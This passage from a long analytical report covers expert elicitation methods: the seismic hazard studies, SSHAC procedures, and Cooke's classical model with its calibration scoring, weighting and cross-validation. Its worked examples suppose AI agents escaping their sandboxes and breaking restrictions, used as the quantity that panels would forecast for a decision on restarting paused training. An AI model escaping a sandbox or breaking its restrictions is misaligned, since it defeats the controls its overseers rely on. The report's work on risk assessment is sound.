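Here N is the yearly number of earthquakes of magnitude m or greater, the logarithm is to base 10, a sets the overall level of activity, and b sets how quickly N falls as m increases. Livermore had asked its experts for a and b and for the uncertainty in each.

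Suppose an expert gives a = 3 and b = 1, which means one earthquake of magnitude 4 or more every ten years and one of magnitude 7 or more every 10,000. She adds that b could be between 0.8 and 1.2. If a stays at 3, the interval between magnitude 7 earthquakes ranges from 400 to 250,000 years. She would probably reject that range if she saw it. The region's records establish the rate of small earthquakes fairly well, so if b is lower than she thought, a must be lower too. Holding the magnitude 4 rate at one every ten years narrows the range for magnitude 7 to between 2,500 and 40,000 years. Because the questionnaire asked about a and b separately, an uncertainty factor of 16 became one of more than 600.

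*Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for Sixty-Nine Nuclear Power Plant Sites*, by Sobel, describes how Livermore went back to its experts in 1992, using interviewers instead of questionnaires. The interviewers showed each expert the region's earthquake record next to the curves implied by his earlier answers. They then asked directly how many earthquakes to expect at two magnitudes, with upper and lower bounds. The experts' preferred values barely changed, but their uncertainty shrank greatly. The ground-motion experts also met to hear the latest research and gave new estimates. The average yearly probability of shaking stronger than 0.2g fell by a factor of 5 to 30, depending on the site.

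The gap between the two studies shrank to small factors, and the National Research Council reported Livermore's conclusion that the original dispute was explained by how the experts had been questioned. This explanation is broadly convincing for the earthquake rates, where better questions alone cut the average by a factor of 5. It is less clear for ground motion, because the new interviews coincided with new research and with expert five's change of mind. The agreement between the two studies also doesn't show that either is right.

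### Levels, roles and review

By then the regulator, the Department of Energy and EPRI had set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to prevent a repeat. Its chairman, Robert Budnitz, had also sat on the Lewis group. In *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis*, Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1997) concluded that studies disagreed mainly because of their procedures, not their earth science. They defined four levels of study so that a sponsor could spend money on issues that were contentious and affected the result.

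| Level | Who judges | How other experts take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One integrator, a person or a team | Mostly through their published work |
| 2 | One integrator | The integrator also contacts them to question their views |
| 3 | One integrator | They debate one another in front of the integrator, usually at workshops |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, led by a facilitator who is also the integrator | Panelists question outside specialists and one another, then give their own probabilities |

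The committee also separated the roles that experts play. A proponent argues for one hypothesis. An evaluator weighs all the hypotheses, including any of her own, and gives each a probability. An integrator combines the assessments and takes responsibility for the result. In earlier studies that responsibility had been so diffuse that some experts felt no connection with the final figures. One person may take several roles in turn, but everyone has to know which one that person is filling at the time.

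Equal weighting can give an unusual view too much influence on a small panel. Suppose one of five panelists insists on a theory that nobody else holds, while the others fairly represent their colleagues. His theory gets 20 percent of the weight. If four more typical specialists joined the panel, he would still be the only believer, and his share would fall to 11 percent. The committee still expected equal weights to be suitable in most cases, provided that the experts had seen the same evidence and had acted as evaluators. If an expert would not act as an evaluator, the facilitator could give him less weight or, under rules agreed with the panel in advance, remove him.

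The integrator has to produce a distribution that represents what the informed technical community would think, including its disagreements. The experts need not agree on the science. At one of the committee's workshops, the experts disagreed about which ground-motion model they would use if they could use only one, but they gave remarkably similar answers when asked to spread weights over all the models.

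Representing a community's views is a safer aim than choosing one view, but it can hide what only one person knows. The engineer in the earlier example, who knew that an old template let training environments reach the internet, was an outlier. The committee's defense is that the panel should represent the "informed" community, meaning one that has seen the panel's evidence and heard its arguments. Colleagues who had looked up the template would have moved toward her view. This works if she can show them the template, but less well if she has only a correct hunch. The National Research Council, whose panel reviewed the committee's work and admired much of it, was not sure that experts can assess the views of a whole community on every relevant issue.

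The committee wanted outside reviewers to be present throughout, at least for complex issues, because a reviewer who sees only the final draft cannot repair a badly run workshop. Reviewers lose some independence this way, since they may be reluctant to condemn a study they helped to steer. The National Research Council panel faced the same problem when the regulator asked it to comment while the committee was still at work, and it tried to stay independent. The panel also found that the committee's final report lacked details of how it had drawn its lessons from earlier studies, which the panel had urged it to document.

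### Cost, and comparison with later evidence

A full exercise takes years. *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes a Level 3 study that ran from April 2008 to December 2011 and cost $7 million, according to Power Magazine. It covered only where earthquakes start and how often, not how the ground shakes. No company would hold training for four years to wait for such a study, when the pauses of 2026 lasted days or weeks. But the owners of 62 plants could use the same model, and so could the developers of new plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Seismic Activities Related to the Process for the Ongoing Assessment* lists documents for individual sites issued between 2023 and 2025, and the supporting work includes a study at the cheaper Level 2. A standing model of the risk, built before anyone needs it and updated for each decision,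 would suit AI better than a new exercise for every pause.

The committee hoped that its procedures would keep results stable for five to ten years unless important new evidence arrived. Such evidence did arrive for the eastern United States. Regulators had taken 1 in 100,000 as the typical yearly probability that shaking at 29 reference sites would exceed what the plants' designers had allowed for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Issue 199* records that preliminary work in 2004 raised this to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because scientists had improved their models of ground motion. PreventionWeb's *New seismic model will refine hazard analysis at US nuclear plants* reported that the source model completed in 2011 would probably raise the estimates again. Careful documentation did not prevent the earlier figures from being several times too low by later standards, but it let analysts replace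 one component and see what changed.

Seismic hazard forecasts can also be tested against actual earthquakes, though this takes longer. Mak and Schorlemmer, in *A Comparison between the Forecast by the United States National Seismic Hazard*, compared the Geological Survey's national hazard maps with the shaking that people and instruments had recorded. To get enough data, they had to pool whole regions, such as California. Such a test can show that a set of forecasts is too high or too low overall, but it provides very little information about any one plant.

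Estimates of reactor accident risk are even harder to check. Suppose a study puts the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and 100 reactors run for ten years without an accident. The probability of that record is 95 percent if the study is right and still 61 percent if the true risk is ten times higher, so the record is almost no help in choosing between the two figures. For this sort of reason, Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, doubted that any analysis could give high confidence that the risk was far below the limit set by experience.

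### What the records could prove

Good records let an outsider check whether the organizers followed their protocol, repeat the calculation and find the inputs that most affected the result. Livermore could diagnose its mistake because it had kept each expert's values of a and b and could show the experts what those values implied. When the regulator later used experts to estimate how often pipes break in reactors, Brothers (2005), in *Review for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission of the Draft NUREG Report*, could examine how the regulator had combined their answers and recommend tests of how much the choice of method mattered. Reviewers of WASH-1400 had struggled to make this kind of check.

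An expert can document her answers completely and explain her reasoning clearly, and still be wrong. Her written reasons show why she gave a narrow range, but not whether her narrow ranges usually contain the true value. To find that out, somebody has to ask her questions with known answers.

European and American authorities did this in a joint project that began in 1991. Both had new computer programs for estimating the harm from a release of radioactive material, and neither knew how uncertain the programs' inputs were. Harper's *Probabilistic accident consequence uncertainty analysis* gives the aim as "credible and traceable" distributions for those inputs. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, the organizers combined the NUREG-1150 procedure with methods from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, where Roger Cooke had developed a way to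 score experts. *Probabilistic Accident Consequence Uncertainty* reports that eight panels took part, on subjects including the spread of material through the air. The panels on early health effects, late health effects and radiation doses inside the body were to have about 10 to 12 experts each.

The organizers asked about physical quantities that were measurable in principle, and worked out the programs' internal settings from the answers. This avoided the mistake Livermore had made with a and b. An expert on air movement can picture the concentration of a gas ten kilometers downwind more easily than a coefficient in someone else's equation, and people who use a different program can use her answer too.

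This also let analysts score the experts on questions with known answers, called seed questions. For example, if scientists have released a harmless tracer gas and measured where it went, an analyst can ask the experts to estimate a reading they have not seen. Research institutes in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands helped to develop the seed questions.

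## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Roger Cooke's classical model scores experts on seed questions, which have known answers, and uses the scores to weight their judgments on the target questions, whose answers nobody knows. It is called classical because it uses classical statistical tests. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, report that more than one hundred panels have used it, in fields from investment banking to public health.

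According to *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999), it is important that everyone with a stake in the decision accepts the rules for scoring and combining the experts' answers in advance. The experts don't have to agree with one another. Anyone who later rejects the result has to explain what was wrong with rules they had accepted. A company and its critics could agree on such rules before either side knows which experts will score well.

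Cooke and Goossens wanted reviewers to see everything, including the experts' names and answers. FSANZ (2024), the food regulator for Australia and New Zealand, describes a version in which no public document links an expert's name to their answers. Reviewers can still reproduce the result, but the public can't check whether the most heavily weighted expert works for a company that wants a particular answer.

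### The calibration score

For each seed question, an expert states her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. These three figures divide the possible answers into four bins. If her percentiles are right, the true answer has a 5 percent chance of falling in the lowest bin, a 45 percent chance for each of the two middle bins, and a 5 percent chance for the highest. The analyst counts how many true answers fell in each bin and calculates

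T = 2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

Here N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a bin, and p is the bin's stated probability (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). ln is the natural logarithm, and Σ is the sum over the four bins. An empty bin adds nothing. T is zero when the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they differ more.

Luck alone will produce some mismatch, so the analyst calculates the probability that an expert whose percentiles were right would get a T at least this large. This p-value is the calibration score. It runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better. With many unrelated seed questions, T follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because any three of the shares determine the fourth).

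Suppose two experts, A and B, answer the same ten seed questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Stated probability | Expected count | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At or below the 5th percentile | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Above the 5th, up to the 50th | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Above the 50th, up to the 95th | 0.45 | 4.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Above the 95th percentile | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

T for A = 20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) = 0.89

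T for B = 20 × (0.4 ln 8 + 0.1 ln 0.222 + 0.2 ln 0.444 + 0.3 ln 6) = 21.1

A's calibration score is about 0.83 and B's is about 0.0001. B is badly overconfident, since seven of the ten answers fell outside his 90 percent ranges.

A did as well as anyone can on ten questions. No one can match the expected counts exactly, because half an answer cannot fall in a bin. Every possible set of counts gives a T of at least 0.89, so an exact calculation would give her a score of 1. She gets 0.83 because the chi-square curve fits poorly with so few questions, as Hanea and Nane (2021) show by simulation in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. They give 20 as the smallest number of questions on which an expert can score 1.

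Small differences in the score mean little. Hanea and Nane compare two experts who give identical ranges on ten questions and differ only in four of their medians. The first expert scores 0.83. The second expert's four medians exactly equal the true answers, but she scores only 0.39, because an answer equal to the median counts in the bin below it. Hanea and Nane would call both experts well calibrated, as they would almost anyone above a threshold such as 0.05. But an expert's weight is proportional to her score, so if the two were equally informative, the second would get less than half the weight of the first because four of her medians were exactly right.

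The score detects an error that a count of misses would not. Suppose an engineer's ranges contain all ten true answers, but every answer lies above her median. Her T is 16.0 and her score is about 0.001. If the questions concern how often AI agents break their restrictions, she has underestimated the danger every time.

If the shares stay the same, doubling the number of questions doubles T. If A's counts were 2, 8, 8 and 2 on 20 questions, her score would fall to 0.62, although her answers would match her probabilities just as closely. Analysts who compare scores from two studies therefore use the smaller number of questions in both calculations. The chi-square step requires the seed questions to be unrelated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that related questions can give a well-calibrated expert a very low score.

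### The information score and the weights

An expert can avoid misses by giving very wide ranges. If her ranges contain all ten answers, with five above her medians and five below, she still gets a calibration score of 0.55. The model therefore also uses an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distributions are.

For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer, if there is one, and usually extends it by 10 percent at each end. This is the background range. The analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly within each of her four bins and calculates

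I = Σ p ln(p/r)

where r is the share of the background range that the bin covers. The information score is the average of I over the questions. When the background range is very wide, covering more than about four powers of ten, the analyst measures it on a logarithmic scale.

For a percentage, the background range can run from 0 to 100. An expert whose three percentiles are 30, 50 and 70 then gets an I of 0.55. One who gives 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, gets about 1.15, roughly double. But an expert with a wide range can also score high. One who gives 15, 17 and 75 also gets about 1.15, because she puts nearly half her probability between 15 and 17.

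The expert's weight is the product of her two scores, provided that her calibration is good enough:

w = C × I if C is at least α, and w = 0 otherwise

Here C is the calibration score and α is the cut-off. The analyst then scales the weights so that they add up to 1.

Suppose A's information score is 1.0 and B, with his narrow ranges, gets 2.5. Even without a cut-off, A's product is 0.83 and B's is 0.00025, so B receives about 0.03 percent of the total weight. B would need an information score above 8,000 to match A. The 322 experts in one of Hanea and Nane's data sets had information scores between 0.25 and 3.81.

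Cooke intended calibration scores to dominate information scores. Cooke and Goossens found that calibration scores in a typical panel vary by a factor of about ten thousand, while information scores seldom vary by more than a factor of three. Information scores therefore matter mainly for distinguishing between experts who are about equally well calibrated.

The analyst combines the experts' distributions by taking a weighted average of their probabilities:

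F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + …

F(x) is each expert's probability that the true answer is x or less. Suppose A and B now answer the target question of how many times AI agents will escape their sandboxes in the three months after a restart. A gives 2, 10 and 31 as her percentiles, and B gives 1, 3 and 5. Spreading their probabilities evenly within the bins gives A a 7.1 percent chance of more than 30 escapes and B a 0.7 percent chance. The combined probability is 7.1 percent with the weights above and 3.9 percent with equal weights. If the risk limit is a 5 percent chance of more than 30 escapes, training stays paused with the weights above but restarts with equal weights. The authority would therefore have to choose the weighting before seeing the answers.

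The same example has a flaw that matters more for catastrophes than for averages. The background range extends beyond A's highest figure by 10 percent of the range's original width and ends at 34, so the combined distribution gives more than 34 escapes a probability of zero. An authority worried about 100 escapes would get that zero even though neither expert stated it. The analyst can choose a wider range, but its endpoint is still an assumption. Asking the experts directly for the probability of more than 100 escapes, or for a percentile much higher than the 95th, would be better.

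### Global, item and equal weights

The model has two kinds of performance weights. Global weights use an expert's average information score over the seed questions, so she has the same weight on every question. Item weights use her information score on each question, so if she gives an unusually wide range because she knows little about the topic, she loses weight on that question only. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, cautions that item weights work only if experts can tell which questions they know less about, and cites anecdotal evidence that training helps.

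Equal weights need no seed questions, and Cooke and Goossens prefer them when nothing better is available. But with equal weights, a single outlier, like Livermore's fifth ground-motion expert, can distort the result, and the combined distribution tends to widen as more experts join. Critics dispute whether performance weights give better answers to new questions.

The weights can be very uneven. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes that Colson and Cooke describe, nine specialists answered 13 seed questions. Two of them, with calibration scores of 0.45 and 0.10, received 65 and 35 percent of the weight, and the other seven received none. One of those seven had the highest information score in the group, 2.34, but a calibration score of about two in a billion.

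### Choosing the cut-off

The analyst chooses the cut-off α by testing the options on the seed questions. Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 0.83, 0.39 and 0.0001. The only choices that matter are to keep all three, to drop the lowest, or to keep only the highest. For each choice, the analyst combines the remaining experts' distributions and scores the combination as if it were another expert. The analyst then uses the cut-off whose combination has the highest product of calibration and information.

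This procedure often removes experts who scored well. Cooke says this is because the remaining experts already supply what the removed ones knew. Global weights gave all the weight to one expert in 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, and item weights did so in 13. They say this usually means that adding a second expert would have diluted the best one's answers. Even if that is statistically sound, a government that convened a panel of 12 to decide whether AI training can restart would have trouble defending a verdict that came from a single member.

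Experts with zero weight still affect the result a little, because their percentiles help set the background range. In a study of melting ice sheets, only two experts had any weight, yet when Hanea and Nane removed one of the others, the combination's calibration score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. An auditor would want to see the analyst drop each expert in turn and repeat the calculation. Cooke and Goossens ask for the same check on the questions. Even with 20 questions, removing one can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of two.

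### In what sense the score rewards honesty

If scores determine how much influence each expert has, an expert may be tempted to give whatever answers score best. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if an expert gets her highest expected score only by stating what she believes.

Many natural scoring rules fail this test. Cooke and Goossens consider one that scores an expert by the probability she gave to whichever outcome occurs. Suppose she believes that three outcomes have probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent. If she reports those probabilities, her expected score is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.38. If she claims to be certain of the first outcome, her expected score is 0.50, so she does better by exaggerating her confidence.

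In the classical model, the product of the two scores is strictly proper only in the long run, as the number of seed questions grows, and only if there is a cut-off. Without a cut-off, an expert could in theory make up for any number of misses by giving extremely narrow ranges, because on any fixed number of questions the calibration score has a lowest possible value but the information score has no upper limit.

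Calleo notes critics' objection that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule. Cooke claims this property only for the product of the scores, and only in the long run, over more questions than any panel answers. With 10 or 15 questions, answering honestly is a sensible strategy, but it is not mathematically guaranteed to be the best one.

The analyst could instead choose the weights that make the combination score highest on the seed questions. *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model* (Cooke, 2016) reports that this option fails because the resulting weights generally bear little relation to how well each expert did. Experts might also skew their answers to influence the result.

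Experts can still answer dishonestly on the target questions, which nobody scores. An employee who wants training to restart could answer every seed question honestly, earn a high weight, and then understate the risk on the target questions. Item weights add to the temptation, because she gains influence on a target question by narrowing her range there, and nobody will check that range against a true answer. Mixing seed and target questions in random order would help, because an expert who cannot tell them apart risks a worse score whenever she distorts an answer. Hanea and Nane mention mixing as a way to deal with fatigue, and they note that experts may not recognize a seed question about something that has yet to happen.

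A scoring rule can also reward honesty without rewarding good probabilities. *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (Nane and Cooke, 2023) describes an expert who gives heads a 50 percent chance on each of 100 coin tosses. A standard rule that scores each toss separately gives her the same total for 100 heads as for 50 heads and 50 tails, although 100 heads would show she was wrong about the coin. The classical model therefore scores a whole set of answers together.

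Nane and Cooke's other example is more debatable. Two forecasters each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, using each of ten levels from 5 to 95 percent equally often. For the first, it rains on exactly the stated share of days at every level. For the second, it never rains when the forecast is below 50 percent and always rains when it is above. A common scoring rule, the quadratic score, rates the second forecaster higher, at 0.84 against 0.67. Nane and Cooke regard this as a defect, because the second forecaster's probabilities are far from the observed frequencies. Anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella would still prefer the second forecaster. But an authority with a 5 percent risk limit has to compare the stated probability with that limit, so a forecaster who says 45 percent when the event never happens would keep training paused for no reason.

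### Averaging percentiles or probabilities

The classical model averages the experts' probabilities at each value. A simpler method is to average their 5th percentiles, medians and 95th percentiles, much as the IDEA protocol averages lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds. The two methods can give very different results.

Suppose one expert's percentiles for the number of escapes in a year are 8, 10 and 12, and another's are 48, 50 and 52. Averaging the percentiles gives 28, 30 and 32, a narrow range around a number that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities with equal weights leaves about half the probability near 10 and half near 50, so the 90 percent range is about 8 to 52. If the risk limit is a 5 percent chance of more than 40 escapes, the averaged percentiles meet it easily, but the averaged probabilities give a chance of about 49 percent.

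*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021) illustrates the difference with two bell curves. Averaging their probabilities produces a curve with two peaks, while averaging their percentiles produces a single bell curve. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, explains that both methods give the same mean, but averaging percentiles tends to give a more confident forecast because it leaves out the spread caused by disagreement between experts.

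Supporters of averaging percentiles see that as an advantage. Colson and Cooke report that Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler recommended it in 2013 because averaged probabilities were often too spread out. Colson and Cooke tested the idea on their 33 studies, weighting every expert equally. Averaging percentiles gave more informative results than averaging probabilities in all but one study, but its calibration score was below 0.05 in 18 studies and below 0.0001 in four, while the lowest score for averaging probabilities was 0.04.

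*Forecast combinations* cites a 2017 study in which averaging percentiles did better than averaging probabilities when the individual forecasts had large biases. The choice depends partly on why the experts disagree. If each expert's error is random, averaging their figures can cancel the errors. If they hold rival theories, such as one expert thinking a new sandbox works and another thinking it has a hole, the truth is probably near one of their answers, not halfway between them. Disagreement over AI risk often looks like the second case, so an authority should avoid a method that hides it.

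### What makes a good seed question

The model assumes that experts who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions, so general knowledge makes a poor test. Colson and Cooke advise against asking for the population of Venice, for example, because specialists do no better than other people on such questions. Cooke and Goossens describe an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions, but not on general ones.

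Hanea and Nane sort seed questions by topic and by whether the answer exists yet:

| | The answer will become known later | The answer already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Same subject as the target question | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Neighboring subject | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

For example, if the target question is what share of Europe's children will be unvaccinated in 2030, the analyst could ask experts for the recent shares shortly before an official report publishes them. The Great Lakes study did something similar with fish catches and spending on angling. When no such data exist, the analyst has to ask about a closely related subject. Researchers studying a new combination of oyster and parasite asked about other combinations of related oysters and parasites.

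Experts who predict the near future well may be less accurate about the distant future, even in the same field. Cooke and Goossens report that Dutch weather forecasters were much better calibrated for the next 12 hours than for later periods. An expert who predicts next month's test results well has therefore not shown that she can predict what a model will do two years after a restart.

The seed questions should have the same form as the target questions. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were good at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how two quantities vary together. Analysts have rarely used the classical model for events that either happen or don't, and it needs many more seed questions for such events. A panel would therefore do better to estimate how many escapes will occur than whether one will.

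Very small counts also cause problems. If an expert's median is 1, the only lower whole number she can give as her 5th percentile is 0, which implies a 5 percent chance of a negative number. The analyst can avoid this by asking about more test runs, so that the expected count is well above 1.

A good question calls for an educated guess, not a fact that some experts remember. The analyst needs specialists to help write such questions, and those specialists then cannot serve on the panel. The background documents must not contain the answers. If the answers already exist and the experts take part remotely, Hanea and Nane want a facilitator to go through the questions with each expert by video call.

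Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions. Hanea and Nane suggest at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with up to 35 target questions, though they say this rests on experience rather than proper studies. They also want organizers to publish every question and state its kind. Outsiders could then judge whether the questions test the right skill. Colson and Cooke warn that reviewers or decision makers who doubt this will also reject the weights.

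## Whether weighting experts by their scores beats averaging them

Performance weighting requires a set of good seed questions and takes away most of the panel's influence over the answer. In return, it should give better probabilities than a plain average of the experts' distributions. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke and Goossens compared the two methods in 45 early cases, and performance weighting scored higher in 44. But they scored the combinations with the same formula that had set the weights, and on the same seed questions. Because the weights favored experts who had done well on those questions, performance weighting could have scored higher even if those experts had only been lucky.

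The fairest test would be to wait for the true answers to the target questions. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, reports that this has been possible in only a few studies, because most of the answers are still unknown when the decision has to be made. Researchers therefore test the weights on seed questions that they did not use to set them.

### Holding back some of the seed questions

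Suppose a panel has answered ten seed questions. In cross-validation, the analyst sets two aside, calculates the weights from the other eight, and uses those weights to combine the experts' answers to the two. She scores this combination and the equally weighted one on those two questions. She repeats this for all 45 possible pairs and averages the scores.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) applied this test to the 33 studies mentioned earlier. Performance weighting had a higher product of calibration and information than averaging in 26 of them. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least that many about once in 1,000 times. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions.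 Performance weighting won in 42, which would happen by chance less than once in five million times.

The gain is smaller than these counts suggest. When Colson and Cooke tested the weights on the same questions used to set them, the product of the two scores was typically 3.4 times as high as with equal weights. On held-back questions, it was only 1.4 times as high, and 1.6 times in the larger set of 49 studies.

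All of this gain came from narrower ranges. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on held-back questions was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights. A perfectly calibrated expert would average about 0.5. In the 33 studies, performance weighting roughly doubled the information score, which corresponds to halving the width of a 90 percent range.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the decision. Suppose equal weights give a 90 percent range of 5 to 45 escapes, performance weights give 15 to 35, and the authority will accept at most a 5 percent chance of more than 40. Training would stay paused under equal weights but restart under performance weights. If the narrower range is right, using performance weights avoids a needless delay. But the authority mainly fears that the number of escapes will be far above the range, and tests on two or three held-back questions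 at a time provide little evidence about how often that happens.

Weighting matters less for single best estimates. In a study of food-borne illness described by Cooke and colleagues, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their medians was 533, while the true number was 200. Combining their full distributions gave a median close to 200, whether the weights were equal or based on performance. Across 570 predictions, the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from the equally weighted distribution's median and 1.65 times the error from the performance-weighted one. Most of the improvement therefore came from combining full distributions, which requires no seed questions. The further gain from performance weights may be overstated, since Cooke and colleagues don't describe testing the weights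 on questions held back from the scoring.

### Whether luck explains the differences

Most experts are bad at stating their own uncertainty. About three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, and so failed the calibration test at the 5 percent level. If all 530 had been well calibrated, only about 27 should have failed.

Poor calibration among individual experts does not by itself count against equal weighting. When overconfident experts put their narrow ranges in different places, the average of their distributions is wide. The equally weighted combinations were well calibrated even though most of the individual experts were not.

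The scores also don't show why some experts did better than others. One may have been tired, and another may have been lucky in the choice of questions. In *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021) tested whether such accidents could explain the differences, and Cooke and colleagues ran the test on all 49 studies. They shuffled each panel's answers among its members, one question at a time. In a panel of 15, the first made-up expert gets one member's percentiles for each question, with the member chosen at random each time. The second draws from the answers that remain, and so on to the fifteenth. The shuffled panel has the same answers as the real one, but any consistent skill has been spread across its members.

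For example, expert A in the previous section missed two of ten true answers with her 90 percent ranges, and expert B missed seven. Shuffling divides the nine misses at random between the two made-up experts. Each misses 4.5 on average, and the split is usually more even than two and seven. Both would probably be poorly calibrated, so the pair's average score would fall.

Cooke and colleagues made 1,000 shuffled panels for each study. The real panel's average calibration score fell in the top 5 percent of the shuffled averages in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three expected if the experts differed only by luck. They estimate that luck alone might still explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the panels.

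The test rules out the idea that the scores are only noise. But even if the experts really differ, ten questions might measure the differences too poorly for the weights to improve on an average. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that anyone who thinks equal weights are at least as good must believe that the experts differ only by luck. They base this argument on the fact that shuffling leaves the equally weighted combination unchanged. The test also can't distinguish a lasting skill from something that affected an expert throughout one session, such as a misunderstanding of what a 5th percentile is.

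### Clemen's test and the replies

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how well performance weighting predicts answers to questions that were not used to set the weights. He left out one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and predicted the missing answer. Performance weighting beat averaging in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, it would win at least that many about one time in five by chance.

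Cooke replied that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weighting, because it raises the weight of the experts who did badly on that question. He illustrates this with a coin that has landed heads five times and tails five times. One expert gives heads an 80 percent chance and the other gives it 20 percent. If each expert's weight is proportional to the probability that he gave to the observed tosses, the two have equal weight and the combined probability of heads is 50 percent. Now remove one of the tails. The first expert's forecast fits the remaining tosses four times better, so he gets 80 percent of the weight:

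probability of heads = 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

The combination therefore gives the missing tail only a 32 percent chance. Likewise, when a head is missing, the combination gives heads too low a chance. Over ten tosses, the weighted combination looks about 100 times worse than a plain average, although the two are identical when all the data are used.

Cooke is right about the bias, and he constructs a similar example for the classical model. Neither example shows how large the bias is in real studies. In the coin example, a single toss also moved an expert's weight from 50 to 80 percent, which is a weakness in the weights themselves.

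Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies. Colson and Cooke later corrected and used the Eggstaff team's program.

| Test | Questions held back | Performance weighting ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Clemen | One at a time | 9 of 14 studies |
| Cooke | Half, with each half predicting the other | 20 of 26 comparisons |
| Eggstaff and colleagues | Every possible split | 45 of 62 studies |
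| Colson and Cooke | About 20 percent | 26 of 33 studies |
| Cooke and colleagues | About 20 percent | 42 of 49 studies |

The rows are not independent, because several tests used the same studies. Lin and Cheng also left out one question at a time. They found a significant advantage for performance weighting in 28 studies but none when they expanded the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke distrust these results because some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those in the original studies.

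The result depends on how many questions are held back for testing. In 2013, Cooke recommended calculating the weights from fewer than half the questions and testing them on at least eight. In 2017, Colson and Cooke calculated the weights from 80 percent of the questions, because weights based on only a few are unstable and differ greatly from the ones the study actually used. This is a good reason, but 80 percent was also one of the two most favorable choices. Performance weighting beat averaging in 26 of the 33 studies when the weights came from 70 or 80 percent of the questions, and in 19 to 25 studies at the other percentages they tried. It did better in most studies at every split, so the finding that it has an advantage is fairly secure. The size of that advantage would be more convincing if they had published a plan fixing the split in advance.

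### Few questions and few people

Cooke also calculated how often a worse-calibrated expert would outscore a better one by chance. He compared a perfectly calibrated expert with a severely overconfident one, whose 90 percent ranges contain only 60 percent of the true answers. With five seed questions, the overconfident expert has a 24 percent chance of getting the higher calibration score. With ten, that chance falls to 14 percent, but the overconfident expert still has a 46 percent chance of scoring above 0.05. Even 50 questions are too few to reliably distinguish a perfectly calibrated expert from one whose 90 percent ranges contain 80 percent of the answers.

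The weights can therefore change a great deal when the analyst removes one question. In the European and American study of how radioactive material spreads through the air, eight experts answered 23 seed questions, and two of them received all the weight, one 77 percent and the other 23. When Cooke removed one question at a time, the first expert's weight ranged from 41 to 100 percent, depending on the question. The weights were even less stable in a 2018 panel on ice sheets.

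Part of the trouble comes from using a p-value as a score, because small differences in it mean little. *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the Great Barrier Reef exercise. The best possible calibration score on its 13 questions was 0.93, and the highest achieved was 0.53, only because one more true answer fell outside the expert's range. The p-value works well for removing experts like B, whose scores are thousands of times lower than A's, but it is a poor guide to how much more weight one good expert deserves than another. An organizer could give equal weight to everyone who scores above 0.05, though that rule would need its own cross-validation.

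The model's advantage over equal weights was larger in studies where it gave all the weight to the best expert. In those studies, the product of the scores on held-back questions was typically 2.0 times as high as with equal weights, compared with 1.4 times in the others. The ratio was also higher where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 (2.1) than where it was lower (1.2). An authority that insisted on spreading the weight more widely might therefore lose much of the benefit.

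Performance weighting can fail badly when a panel has no good expert. Cooke describes a medical panel on fistula in which all eight experts scored poorly. When he calculated the weights from only one or two of the ten questions, an expert could do well on those by luck, receive most of the weight and then do badly on the rest. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in only 21 of 55 such trials. Yet Colson and Cooke, who calculated the weights from eight questions, count the same panel as a success. Hanea and Nane conclude from the accumulated evidence that equal weights are much better when every expert is very poorly calibrated.

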